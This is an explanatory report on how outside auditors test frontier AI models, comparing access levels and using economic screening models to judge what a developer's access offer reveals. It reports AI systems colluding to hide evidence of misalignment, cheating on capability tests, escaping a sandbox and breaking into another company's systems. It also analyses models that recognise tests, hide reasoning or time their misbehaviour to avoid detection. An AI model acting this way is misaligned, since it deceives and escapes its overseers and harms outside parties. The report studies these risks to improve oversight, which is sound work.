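# Can graded access for outside auditors reveal what an AI developer knows about its model's safety?

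## What auditors are allowed to see, and what the developer knows that they do not

Companies that build advanced AI models often let outside groups test a new model before its release. These groups look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and for signs that the model deceives people or evades control. The company usually knows more about the model's safety than the groups do, and it decides how much of the model they may use, which records they may read and how long they have.

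Suppose a developer gives an outside team three weeks with a new model. The team may send prompts through an API (the kind of programming interface customers use) and read the replies, but it may not look at the model's internals. The developer will answer some written questions but will not share any test reports. After three weeks, the team has found nothing serious. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, gives an example of what such a team could honestly write: "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". That statement would be true if the model were safe, but also if the dangerous ability took a fourth week to elicit, or if the developer had already seen the ability in its own tests and offered three weeks because the team would not find it in that time. When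 the team interprets its results, it therefore also has to consider why the developer offered those terms.

The word "auditor" overstates the role of such a team. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. METR, a nonprofit that has tested models from several of the largest developers, wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude in its early work on them. METR worked under nondisclosure agreements, had no right or duty to report its findings to outsiders, and lacked the access for a proper evaluation. Its testers could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on examples of their own) and never saw the version that OpenAI released.

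METR has since gained more access and now describes its work with developers as evaluations, incident investigations and published assessments. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it warned readers not to treat the result as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information. (METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions.) "Auditor" here still means any outside party that examines a model or a developer's safety practices and reports on them. All such parties must reach conclusions from access that someone better informed has chosen, whatever their title or legal powers.

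### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what a developer can grant into use of the model, information about it, and time. The paper combines these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, and matches them to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

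| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do | What the developer risks or spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Prompts and replies, including the model's written reasoning; versions without refusal training; the system prompt; details of the safeguards; the developer's word on its internal tests; at least 20 business days | Find obvious dangers; estimate what the model could do if its safeguards failed | Misuse of the unguarded versions; staff time to set up and supervise the tests |
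| AL2 (grey-box) | All of AL1, plus fine-tuning, the probabilities behind each word of a reply, the responses of safety filters, and a detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests | Draw out hidden abilities; measure more precisely; aim attacks at the safeguards | Clues to the model's size and design; leaks of methods for getting past the safeguards |
| AL3 (white-box) | All of AL2, plus the model's internal computations, the make-up of its training data, and full internal test reports; more than 20 business days | Look inside the model for signs of deception or deliberate underperformance; check the developer's claims against its records | Reconstruction of parts of the model; exposure of training methods; a longer claim on staff and on the release date |

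At AL1 the auditor works by sampling, which means asking many questions in many phrasings and reading the replies. A model that fails a dangerous task may lack the ability or may have refused, so AL1 includes a "helpful-only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse. AL1 also includes the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Sampling can still miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in a thousand tries, an auditor who runs the test a thousand times has a 37% chance of never seeing it (0.999^1000). At AL2 the auditor can read the probability that the model gave to each word, and so needs fewer runs for the same precision. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts do not.

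AL3 adds activations (the numbers that pass between the network's layers as it computes) and gradients (which show how small changes inside the model would alter its output). An auditor can use them to search for internal patterns that accompany lying, or to attack the model from the inside. As of January 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) the developer keeps secret. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that deeper access mattered far more for catching manipulated answers than for measuring how unfairly a model treats different groups.

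Researchers define the levels of access differently. Charnock and colleagues count the raw chain of thought as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box. Fine-tuning is grey-box in the first scheme, but the second puts it in a separate category, "outside-the-box", along with training data, source code, logs and company documents. Readers therefore learn little from the term "grey-box access" unless the auditor lists what it received.

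Developers' strongest objection is that access could expose their secrets, and the risk is real. Outsiders can infer a model's architecture from its word probabilities, and they may recover some of its parameters if they also have activations and gradients. An auditor who serves several companies may also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can contain most of this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers, restricting accounts and having sensitive documents read on site, and they judge AL2 to be within developers' reach today. Those precautions take time from staff who may be busy with the release, and Charnock and colleagues don't estimate how many hours. Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an audit of a few weeks or months through an API would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000, that one lasting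 months with grey-box access and staff interviews would cost $1 million or more, and that continuous oversight would cost several million dollars a year.

The three-week offer is only 15 business days, less than even AL1 requires. It is still longer than the week or so that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had. But according to Charnock and colleagues, auditors given one to three weeks can often identify only obvious problems. They run the tests they already have and lack time to design new ones or repeat those that broke. Extra documents would not help much, because the auditors would not have time to read them.

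Brundage and colleagues use a four-step scale to grade how far anyone can rely on an audit's conclusions. An audit based on a few weeks of API access belongs on the lowest step, where the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect intentional concealment. On the second step, the auditor checks much more for itself but still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. Only the top two steps aim to rule out deception, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues called the third at least very difficult and the fourth infeasible.

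### What the developer knows

The developer has tested many versions of the model and chooses which results to pass on. It might report only tests run with the safeguards switched on, which make the model look less dangerous than it would be if somebody got past them. At AL1 the auditor gets only the developer's assertions about such tests. Charnock and colleagues mention one case in which OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a longer "assurance checklist" for OpenAI's GPT-5, and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. This is a sensible use of private knowledge, but the added confidence depends on how reliable the answers are.

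The developer also knows about incidents of misbehaviour. Its staff may use a model for months before the public does, so early misbehaviour tends to happen inside the company. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what its makers intended). METR's own testing had focused on what the model could do, and OpenAI's reports provided some evidence of what it was inclined to do.

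Training records can help an auditor judge whether to trust a model's chain of thought. If a developer penalises a model whenever its chain of thought looks bad, the model may learn to write innocent reasoning while still misbehaving. An auditor cannot tell from the model's replies alone whether this has happened. METR counted it in OpenAI's favour that the company refrained from such training. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* goes further and proposes analysing whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment.

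A developer may also know which internal uses of its model nobody monitors, or which alarms nobody reads. Its staff hold opinions that never reach a report. Brundage and colleagues list interviews, escalation threads and casual conversations among the sources an auditor might want, and Boeing's experience with the 737 MAX suggests why. Boeing employees certified parts of the aircraft on behalf of the American regulator. In internal surveys, 39% of them perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns, which testing the aircraft's parts would not have revealed.

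Developers share some of what they know with outside auditors. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, along with non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going.

### What nobody knows

Some of what an auditor wants to know is not in the developer's files. METR usually measures a model by the length of software task it can complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a person. GPT-5.6 Sol made this measurement unreliable by cheating, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (95% confidence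 interval 13 to 11,400 hours) if it discarded the affected attempts. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. OpenAI's private scores on other benchmarks reduced the uncertainty by helping to persuade METR that the model was not far beyond its rivals. But the estimates vary so widely because they depend on how cheating is counted, and even a fully candid developer would have to decide how to count it.

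Developers can also be wrong about things they believe they have checked. METR's *Updates* lists two engagements in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which outside researchers spent three weeks attacking the company's internal monitoring and found vulnerabilities that METR calls novel. A company that had vouched for its monitoring a month earlier could have been sincere but wrong. If 5 of every 100 models that a developer sincerely judges safe are unsafe (an invented figure), an auditor who knew exactly what the developer believed would still face a 5% chance that a model judged safe was unsafe.

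### Truthful disclosure and full disclosure

Public commitments tend to ask developers for something between truthful disclosure, which means saying only what they believe, and full disclosure, which means saying everything they know. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, quotes the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which sixteen companies promised to be open about how they assess and manage risk. They exempted anything that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society, and promised to share more detail with "trusted actors" such as their home governments. A company can keep these promises and still withhold a good deal from the public.

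Limiting what auditors may investigate has the same effect as withholding answers. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only outside investigation, according to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, reports that virtually all the data came from 7 to 13 July, and that the agreement did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. Even if OpenAI answered every question truthfully, the investigators would have learned nothing about whether the safeguards worked.

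### How an offer can reveal what its maker knows

Economists have terms for this situation, which a used-car sale can illustrate. The seller knows whether the gearbox is failing, but the buyer does not. Economists call this private information, here whether the car is good or bad, the seller's type. Because the seller has private information and also sets the terms of the sale, the seller is an informed principal.

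Suppose first that the seller offers a ten-minute test drive. A failing gearbox will probably last ten minutes, so owners of both good and bad cars make the offer, which is called pooling. If half the cars on the market are bad, a buyer who hears the offer should still think there is a 50% chance that the car is bad.

Suppose buyers will pay £800 more for a car with a year's warranty. The owner of a good car expects £100 of repairs, so offering the warranty gains them £700. The owner of a bad car expects £1,500 of repairs and would lose £700. Only good cars come with a warranty, so the buyer can tell them apart without inspecting them. This outcome is separating, and the warranty is a signal, an action from which others can infer the type. It works because the premium is between the two repair costs. A buyer could get the same result by offering two prices, one with a warranty and one £800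 lower without, and seeing which the seller picks. Any arrangement that reveals types by leading them to behave differently is a screen.

A developer with a new model is an informed principal. Its type is what it privately knows, such as whether its own tests suggest that the model is safe. Three weeks of black-box access looks much like a test drive, since a developer with a worrying result in its files could offer it at little risk. White-box access and full test reports look more like a warranty, because a developer with something to hide has more to lose from them. The comparison is imperfect because deep access also exposes trade secrets, whether or not the model is safe, so a developer with a safe model may still refuse it. Sellers of other products have found a middle course: they give everyone full access for a set time, then charge a price for further access that only convinced buyers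 will pay.

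## What changes when the buyer is an auditor

*From Doubt to Devotion* (Gan and Wu, 2025) models a software company that sells a service to a small business. The company knows from its data on other clients whether the service suits the business, but the business does not. If the match is good, the business gets occasional rewards, such as jumps in sales, at random times, and restricted access makes them rarer. If the match is bad, it never gets one, so a single reward proves that the match is good. Gan and Wu find that sellers with good and bad matches can both end up offering the same trial mechanism, with full access at first and a price for access after that.

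An audit has counterparts to all of these, but each differs from the original in some way.

| In the trial | In the audit | Where the comparison breaks |
|---|---|---|
| The seller knows the match | The developer knows its own tests and incidents | The developer may sincerely be wrong about safety |
| The buyer doubts the match | The auditor doubts the model's safety | The buyer decides for itself; the auditor reports to others |
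| The match is good or bad | The model is safe or unsafe | A match concerns one buyer; an unsafe model can harm anyone |
| A reward proves a good match | A hazard proves an unsafe model | The event that settles the question is now bad news |
| The buyer pays a price | The developer bears the cost of access | The auditor pays nothing, so payment reveals nothing about its opinion |
| A convinced buyer upgrades | A doubtful auditor needs deeper access | The demand for more comes from the opposite state of mind |

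### Learning from bad news

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that the match is good, and an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is safe. Each uses the product long enough that a good match would have a 45% chance of producing a reward, and an unsafe model would have a 45% chance of producing a visible hazard. If nothing happens, the buyer's confidence falls to 35% and the auditor's rises to 65%.

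The buyer's case is good-news learning, because a welcome event settles the question. Audits mostly rely on bad-news learning. One dangerous answer can prove a defect, while a thousand harmless answers only make the auditor more confident that there isn't one. Keller and Rady (2015) model this kind of learning with several parties who try to work out the failure rate of new equipment from its breakdowns. Their example is aircraft batteries. After lithium-ion batteries caused fires on Boeing's 787 Dreamliners, Airbus went back to nickel–cadmium for its A350. Uneventful flights could have made Airbus more confident in the new battery, but could not have proved it safe.

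An auditor can confirm some reassuring facts from the training records, such as that the developer never penalised the model's chain of thought. But no single document proves that a model lacks every dangerous ability.

The direction of the news also affects how many kinds of trial a seller should offer. Hou (2022), in *Sequential Screening via Trial Versions*, asks why some firms sell trials in several sizes while others offer only one. In Hou's model, each buyer privately knows how likely they are to value the product, while the firm knows only how that likelihood varies across the market. The firm offers a menu of options, each with a trial size, a price for the trial and a unit price for continuing. A larger trial is more likely to bring the news, good or bad.

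With good-news learning, the firm earns the most by offering a range of trial sizes. Optimistic buyers choose larger trials, and the firm prices the upgrade at its full value to a satisfied buyer. Hou's example is a video game that bores players at first and grips them later. Game companies often sell a new player's first top-up in tiers, and the players who expect to like the game buy the larger ones. The menu works because good news makes all buyers who receive it equally certain, however doubtful they were at the start.

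With bad-news learning, the firm does best with a single trial. Hou's example is a mobile phone plan that works well until the day the connection fails. Buyers who have met no failure are more confident but not certain, so the initial optimists will still pay more to continue than the initial doubters. The firm would like to sell optimists a small, cheap trial with an expensive upgrade, and doubters a larger trial with a cheap upgrade. But doubters would then choose the cheap trial and never upgrade, while optimists would choose the option with the cheap upgrade because they expect to use it. Once Hou rules out such switching, one trial size, one trial price and one upgrade price remain. The most optimistic buyers upgrade unless they get bad news, and the least optimistic buy nothing. In some markets, a group in the middle takes the trial but doesn't upgrade.

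Hou's model doesn't show that developers should offer every auditor the same access, because the firm in it wants to extract money from buyers who differ in their optimism, and auditors pay nothing. Hou also has in mind products that suit some people and not others, and notes that buyers can learn about objective quality in other ways, such as reviews and third-party certification. Safety is closer to objective quality, and the auditor is the third party who would certify it. Hou's observation about who needs information does apply to audits: when only bad news is conclusive, an optimist can make do with a small trial.

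### Who pays, who bears the risk and who wants more

In a trial, the price pays the seller and also shows what the buyer has learned, since only a convinced buyer pays it. Auditors give no such sign. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and makes heavy use of free tokens (units of model use) that they supply. When money does change hands, the developer usually pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they examine may come to approve them without real scrutiny, as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They suggest research into other sources of payment, including insurers, funds run by a regulator, and an industry-wide levy.

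Even without a fee, auditors depend on the developer because they need its goodwill to see its next model. Brundage and colleagues think this may put implicit pressure on auditors to avoid findings that could end the relationship. By contrast, a software buyer who dislikes the trial can say so and leave without losing anything.

In Gan and Wu's model, the buyer also bears the loss if it misjudges the trial, and a bargain that suits the buyer and seller leaves nobody else worse off. But if an auditor wrongly passes an AI model, much of the harm may fall on users and on people who have never heard of the audit. Brundage and colleagues describe these outsiders as the people most affected by AI systems that they have little ability to scrutinise. The developer and auditor could therefore be content with three weeks of black-box testing even if a deeper audit would benefit the public by far more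 than it cost.

Finally, people upgrade from a trial when they like what they have seen. An auditor who was confident at the start and has found nothing can stop, but one who is still uneasy needs white-box access or the internal test reports, and asks for them when the developer may be least willing to agree.

### A small model of an audit

The following mathematical model is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let the depth of an audit, x, be the rate at which full access would expose a hazard, times the share of full access the auditor gets, times the length of the audit. Suppose full access to an unsafe model would expose a hazard about once every ten working days. A 15-day audit with 40% of full access then has a depth of 0.1 × 0.4 × 15 = 0.6, and a 30-day audit with full access has a depth of 0.1 × 1 × 30 = 3.

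An unsafe model passes with probability e^(−x), where e is about 2.718. That is 55% at depth 0.6 and 5% at depth 3. Assume for now that a safe model always passes. If the auditor's belief that the model is safe starts at s, a clean result raises it to

s / (s + (1 − s)e^(−x)).

A starting belief of 50% rises to 65% at depth 0.6 and to 95% at depth 3. Hou has an equivalent formula for a buyer who has encountered no bad news. The difference is that Hou's buyer is certain to encounter any bad news by the time they have consumed the whole product, a point an auditor never reaches.

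The formula also shows that an auditor with more initial doubt needs deeper access. To reach 90% confidence after a clean result, an auditor who starts at 80% needs a depth of 0.81, one who starts at 50% needs 2.20, and one who starts at 20% needs 3.58.

Developers choose whether to take part, so the model needs payoffs. Let B be the value of the auditor's approval, D the developer's loss if the auditor exposes a hazard, and R what the developer gets if it goes without the audit. K(x) is the cost of granting access of depth x, which includes staff time, delays and the risk of leaks. A developer that knows its model is unsafe gets B with probability e^(−x), loses D otherwise, and pays K(x) either way. It stays out if

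e^(−x)(B + D) − D − K(x) ≤ R.

A developer that knows its model is safe takes part if B − K(x) ≥ R.

The table shows what each type can expect at several depths when B = 1, D = 0.5, R = 0.2 and K(x) = 0.1 + 0.3x. The beliefs in the third column start from 50% and reflect only the test result, not what the auditor might infer from the developer's decision to take part.

| Depth x | Chance that an unsafe model passes | Belief after a clean result | Unsafe developer's expected payoff | Safe developer's payoff | Who takes part |
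|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 74% | 57% | 0.42 | 0.81 | Both |
| 0.47 | 63% | 61% | 0.20 | 0.76 | Safe only |
| 1.00 | 37% | 73% | −0.35 | 0.60 | Safe only |
| 2.33 | 10% | 91% | −1.15 | 0.20 | Safe only |
| 3.00 | 5% | 95% | −1.43 | 0.00 | Neither |

The audit works as a screen between depths of about 0.47 and 2.33. If it is shallower, an unsafe developer does better by gambling on a pass. If it is deeper, even a safe developer finds the access too burdensome. Depth 3 would give the auditor 95% confidence from the tests alone, but no developer would agree to it, because the burden would be as great as the benefit of approval. An auditor who wants 90% confidence from the tests can get enough voluntary access only if it starts out at least 47% confident, because a more doubtful auditor would need a depth that safe developers refuse.

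At the shallow end of this range, an unsafe model would still pass 63% of the time. The screen works by deterring the unsafe developer, because a 37% risk of exposure, on top of the cost of access, makes taking part no better than staying out. Almost all of the auditor's information then comes from the developer's decision to take part. If every developer calculated this way, the auditor could be certain that a participant's model was safe before running any tests. It would still have to run them, because unsafe developers who expected it to skip the tests would not be deterred. And if a developer is reckless or overestimates its ability to hide a hazard, a clean result at this depth justifies only 61% confidence that the model is safe.

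Screening fails completely if R rises to 0.95. Even the shallowest audit gives a safe developer at most 0.9, which is less than it gets by refusing. Safe and unsafe developers therefore both refuse, and the auditor learns nothing from a refusal. A company in this position can sell its model nearly as well without the auditor's approval as with it.

False alarms weaken the screen in a similar way. If the auditor wrongly reports a hazard in 20% of safe models, while unsafe models pass as often as before, a safe developer loses D one time in five and the upper limit drops from 2.33 to about 1.33. At a false-alarm rate of about 37%, no workable depth remains. The model holds this rate fixed, which may be too pessimistic about deep audits. Charnock and colleagues expect more time and access to reduce both false alarms and missed hazards, because auditors can rerun tests and have more context for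 interpreting the results.

### A published model with the same logic

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a regulator that wants companies with compliant models to enter the market and companies with non-compliant models to stay out. Each company pays a fee to enter. The regulator then samples the model's behaviour through black-box access and grants a licence whose value depends on the evidence, up to a cap. For this to work, all compliant companies and no others must expect to earn more than the fee.

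If the licence is a simple pass-or-fail prize, a non-compliant model's chance of passing must be no more than the fee divided by the prize. The illustrative model gives the same rule when D and R are zero, because the unsafe developer's condition reduces to e^(−x) ≤ K/B. The test must therefore be very accurate when the fee is small relative to the prize.

In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments, the fee was 15 and the prize was capped at 250, so a non-compliant company had at most a 6% chance of winning the full prize. The models had to tell land birds from water birds in photographs. In the training data, 95% of the water birds appeared against water, so a model could learn to judge by the background. A model trained in the ordinary way often relied on that shortcut and did not earn back the fee. A model trained to resist the shortcut reached the cap, mainly because it did better on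 hard cases such as water birds on land.

Singh and colleagues also prove that a scheme of this kind can sort companies perfectly only if every random mixture of prohibited behaviours is itself prohibited. (In their terms, the set of non-compliant evidence distributions must be closed and convex.) Checklists usually fail this condition. In a simulation, a company mixed three prohibited patterns of behaviour at random. A regulator that checked the evidence against each pattern in turn granted the company a licence, because the mixture matched none of them. A regulator that also prohibited the mixtures did not license the company.

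This matters for safety audits, which tend to be checklists: a model fails if it is too dangerous in biology, cyberattacks, or deception. A developer that routes questions among several models could produce evidence that fits no single prohibited pattern. Prohibiting all mixtures closes this loophole but also excludes some companies that do comply.

Their result applies to a simpler setting than an access negotiation. The regulator sees only outputs, companies know exactly what evidence their AI models will produce, and nobody can gain more certainty by inspecting a model's internals. But the result confirms that the screen in the illustrative model does not depend on one convenient set of numbers.

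### Mistaken developers and models that recognise tests

A developer's decision to take part reveals only what the developer believes about its model. If developers who think their model is safe are right 80% of the time, agreeing to an audit cannot raise the auditor's confidence that the model is safe above 80%, even if every developer with doubts stays out. Any further increase has to come from the tests. A clean result raises that confidence from 80% to 86% at the shallow end of the workable range of access depths, and to 88% at depth 0.6.

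The possibility of honest error also makes developers more cautious. A developer that knows it has a 20% chance of being wrong must account for the risk of being exposed itself, so the deepest audit it will accept falls from 2.33 to about 1.55. A clean result at that depth still gives 95% confidence, so the auditor can reach high confidence if it uses most of the depth the developer will accept. An auditor that relied on deterrence and stopped at 0.47 would miss most of the sincere mistakes.

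A different problem is that some models already recognise tests sometimes, and a model that behaves well whenever it notices a test can pass one of any length. Suppose an unsafe model recognises the whole audit and behaves well with probability 0.3, and otherwise shows unsafe behaviour at the usual rate. It passes an audit of depth x with probability 0.3 + 0.7e^(−x), which never falls below 30%. A clean result at depth 3 then gives the auditor 75% confidence instead of 95%, and confidence can't exceed 77% at any depth. Deterrence also weakens, as the lower limit of the workable range rises from 0.47 to about 0.65.

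*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) examines what happens if the model also chooses how often to misbehave. Its example is a coding assistant that goes through 1,000 tests and then does 10,000 real tasks, with a 50% chance that it is misaligned. If a misaligned assistant planted a security flaw in a random 1% of its work, 1,000 clean tests would cut the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. That corresponds to an audit depth of about 10.

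Suppose the assistant can choose its own rate of misbehaviour but cannot tell tests from real work. If it values only undetected flaws, its best choice is to misbehave about once in 1,000 tasks. It then escapes detection 37% of the time and goes on to plant about ten flaws. The depth of this audit is 1, and extra tests do not increase it. With 10,000 tests, by the same formula, the assistant's best choice is to misbehave once in 10,000 tasks. It still escapes 37% of the time, but goes on to plant only about one flaw. The extra tests reduce the damage but do not make the auditor more likely to catch the assistant.

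An assistant that can always tell a test from real work will behave perfectly in the tests, so the tests give no evidence about what it will do afterwards. Kovařík and colleagues find that partial recognition can be just as bad. Suppose the assistant sometimes sees something that could occur only in real use, such as a real customer's live system. If these signs are common enough, it can do best by behaving well until it sees one, in which case no number of tests would catch it. In a further variant, the assistant can do harm that the evaluator cannot distinguish from good work, so even a flawless record is weak evidence that the assistant is safe.

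Kovařík and colleagues caution against treating results about such simple models as results about reality, and that caution also applies to the numbers here. An auditor cannot look up the probability that a model recognises a test, or the rate at which a hidden hazard would appear. The numbers are useful for showing how the outcome changes when one of these quantities changes.

### What would repair the screen, and at what cost

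The next table shows how changing one or two of the model's assumptions affects the workable range.

| Change | Depths at which only safe developers take part |
|---|---|
| None | 0.47 to 2.33 |
| Loss from exposure doubles, to D = 1 | 0.35 to 2.33 |
| Going without the audit brings nothing, R = 0 | 0.64 to 3.00 |
| Each unit of depth costs half as much, K = 0.1 + 0.15x | 0.53 to 4.67 |
| 20% of safe models cause false alarms | 0.47 to 1.33 |
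| 20% false alarms, and D = 1 | 0.35 to 1.00 |
| Unsafe models recognise the audit with probability 0.3 | 0.65 to 2.33 |

A larger penalty for exposure discourages unsafe developers from gambling on shallow audits, but the penalty has to grow quickly as audits become shallower. At depth 0.2 the loss from exposure must be about 2.5 times the value of approval, and at depth 0.05 about 13 times. At depth zero no penalty is large enough, because the auditor never finds anything. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proves a general version of this point for insurance contracts on AI agents: no finite penalty can secure truthful reports if some false report is both profitable and impossible to detect. The contract designer must then improve the verification, remove that report from the options, or accept that some parties will lie.

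Large penalties also make safe developers less willing to accept audits when auditors make mistakes. With a 20% false-alarm rate, doubling the penalty lowers the deepest audit they will accept from 1.33 to 1.00, and at D = 2.5 they refuse every audit. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives audit policies for agents who may misreport, but leaves open the problem of noisy or partial verification, which is the best an auditor with three weeks of API access can do.

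Publicity is one source of D, since a finding that nobody hears about does little harm to the developer's reputation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out a range of disclosure terms for auditors who work inside a developer. Complete secrecy may make developers more willing to host them, but it removes public pressure to fix serious problems. One compromise is an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings but still makes the purpose and dates of the engagement public. In the illustrative model, if a developer that fails can suppress the finding and carry on as if it had never been audited, it loses only the cost of access, and the lower limit rises from 0.47 to about 0.83. Publishing the dates should restore some of the deterrent if readers notice that a report is missing.

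If safe developers skip the audit because they do well enough without it, the remedy is to make skipping it less attractive. Brundage and colleagues propose audit requirements in government procurement, and they want governments to settle whether insurance covers AI risks. In the model, lowering R from 0.95 to 0.2 turns a screen that never works into one that works over a wide range. Lowering R further pushes unsafe developers into the audit as well, and at R = 0 they stay out only once the audit reaches a depth of 0.64. If every developer has to take part, participation carries no information, and the auditor is back to 65% after a clean result at depth 0.6. A mandatory audit could still catch some unsafe models, but it would also burden small companies. Brundage and colleagues fear that startups without the capacity for even a basic audit might not launch their products.

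Making deep access cheaper widens the range the most. If each unit of depth costs half as much, a safe developer accepts audits up to 4.67. Depth 3 then costs 0.55 instead of 1, which makes 95% confidence from the tests alone achievable. Unsafe developers also save money, but this raises the lower limit only to 0.53.

Having the auditor work on the developer's premises, as other industries routinely do with sensitive documents, can reduce the risk of leaks. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Developers may lack the experienced staff these arrangements need, although a dedicated liaison and standard terms would save some of the time now spent on negotiation. The rest of the audit team and the public must also trust the few people who saw the evidence. Secure computing methods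 might eventually let auditors analyse a model without exposing it, but Charnock and colleagues judge that these methods must first become more efficient on large computations.

Cheap access does little to address the model's ability to recognize tests if the auditor only runs more of the same tests. Lowering the probability of recognition from 0.3 to 0.15 raises confidence at depth 3 from 75% to 84%, while unlimited depth at 0.3 raises it to no more than 77%. The auditor would do better to use its access for more realistic tests, or for records of what the model did when the developer's staff used it for real work. Looking inside the model may also help, although Kovařík and colleagues warn that an advanced model might learn to mislead those methods too.

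Sincere mistakes call for another approach, because penalties and incentives to take part act only on what a developer already believes. The auditor could have a right to deeper access whenever its first look raises doubts. Suppose every audit starts at depth 0.6 and continues to depth 3 if something looks suspicious, which happens with 45% of unsafe models and, through false alarms, with 20% of safe ones. Suppose the deeper look always shows whether the model is safe. The burden of access then averages 0.42 for a safe developer and 0.60 for an unsafe one. Like a used-car warranty, the arrangement is a greater burden on the party with the worse product. The safe developer ends up with 0.58, compared with 0.42 if a false alarm at depth 0.6 were final.

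The developer has to agree to this rule before anyone knows the results and must not be able to withdraw once the auditor becomes suspicious. It also has to keep staff and release dates flexible in case the audit runs long. Auditors might exaggerate their doubts to see more, so the agreement needs a definition of doubt or somebody to settle disputes. The rule does not help detect the 55% of unsafe models that show no sign of trouble at depth 0.6. To catch those, an auditor that has found nothing wrong must still be able to ask for more access because it has seen too little.

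## What an offer, a refusal or a redaction tells the auditor

An auditor can take a generous offer of access as a sign of safety only if a developer with an unsafe model would lose by making the same offer. Refusals and redactions are also ambiguous, because a developer may withhold information to hide a hazard or to protect a trade secret, and a blacked-out page looks the same in either case.

### What a generous offer reveals

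*Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal* (Myerson, 1983) describes a dilemma for a principal, the party that sets the terms, when it has private information. To keep that information hidden, it must choose the same terms whatever it knows, but what it knows may affect which terms it prefers. The inscrutability principle resolves the dilemma by showing that any equilibrium (a pattern in which nobody gains by acting differently) where principals who know different things make different offers can be replaced by another with the same results, in which they all make the same offer and the differences come out afterwards.

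In the used-car example, owners of good cars offered a warranty for £800 extra and owners of bad cars didn't. Every owner could instead advertise the same contract, under which the buyer agrees to the purchase and the seller then decides whether to add the warranty and the £800. The same cars end up with warranties, but the advertisement no longer reveals which cars are good. Deb, Pai and Roesler (2023), in *How Informed Do You Want Your Principal to Be?*, explain that the buyer goes along with this because the outcome in each case is the same as before and the buyer has less information on which to base a refusal.

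So an auditor who receives the same standard offer from two developers can't conclude that they know the same things. Similarly, both types of seller in Gan and Wu's model offer the same trial. The auditor may learn more from what each developer does under the agreement, for example if the developer can choose in the first week between handing over its internal test reports and accepting a longer test. But the principle shows only that a common offer could produce the same results. Real offers differ, and economists disagree about what the differences mean.

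In the model in *Signaling Product Quality Through a Trial Period*, a note in *Operations Research*, firms with better products offer longer free trials, charge more and earn more, so a longer trial signals a better product. Wang and Özkan-Seely extend that model in *Entrant's Product Quality Signaling through a Trial Period in a Competitive Market* and describe the two effects behind it. The first is that buyers learn the product's quality during the trial. If buyers expect a quality of 10 and the truth is 6, the average buyer values the product at 8 halfway through the longest possible trial and at 6 by the end. A longer trial therefore reduces what a firm with a poor product gains by imitating a firm with a good one.

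The second effect is dispersion. During a trial, some buyers discover that the product suits them and others that it doesn't, which makes it harder for the firm to set one price that nearly everybody will pay. For this reason, a monopolist whose quality everyone already knew would offer no trial. When buyers don't know the quality, the better firm offers a trial just long enough that the worse firm won't copy it, and the worse firm offers none. Under competition, even a weak newcomer may have a reason to offer a trial, because varied tastes can weaken price competition. But in every separating equilibrium, the better newcomer offers the longer trial.

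*Free Product Trials* (Lubensky and Schmidbauer, 2019) reaches this conclusion or its opposite, depending on when the firm decides. In its model, a product's value to a buyer is its quality plus how well it matches the buyer's taste. The firm knows only the quality, and a trial shows the buyer both. In one example, production is free, quality lies between 0 and 1, and match adds between 0 and 0.5. Firms that offer no trial can charge 0.50. A firm of quality 0.8 does better with a trial, because even its least satisfied buyer will pay 0.80. A firm of quality 0.4 does worse, because its best price after a trial is 0.45 and a tenth of buyers refuse to pay it. Only firms with a quality of at least 0.5 offer trials.

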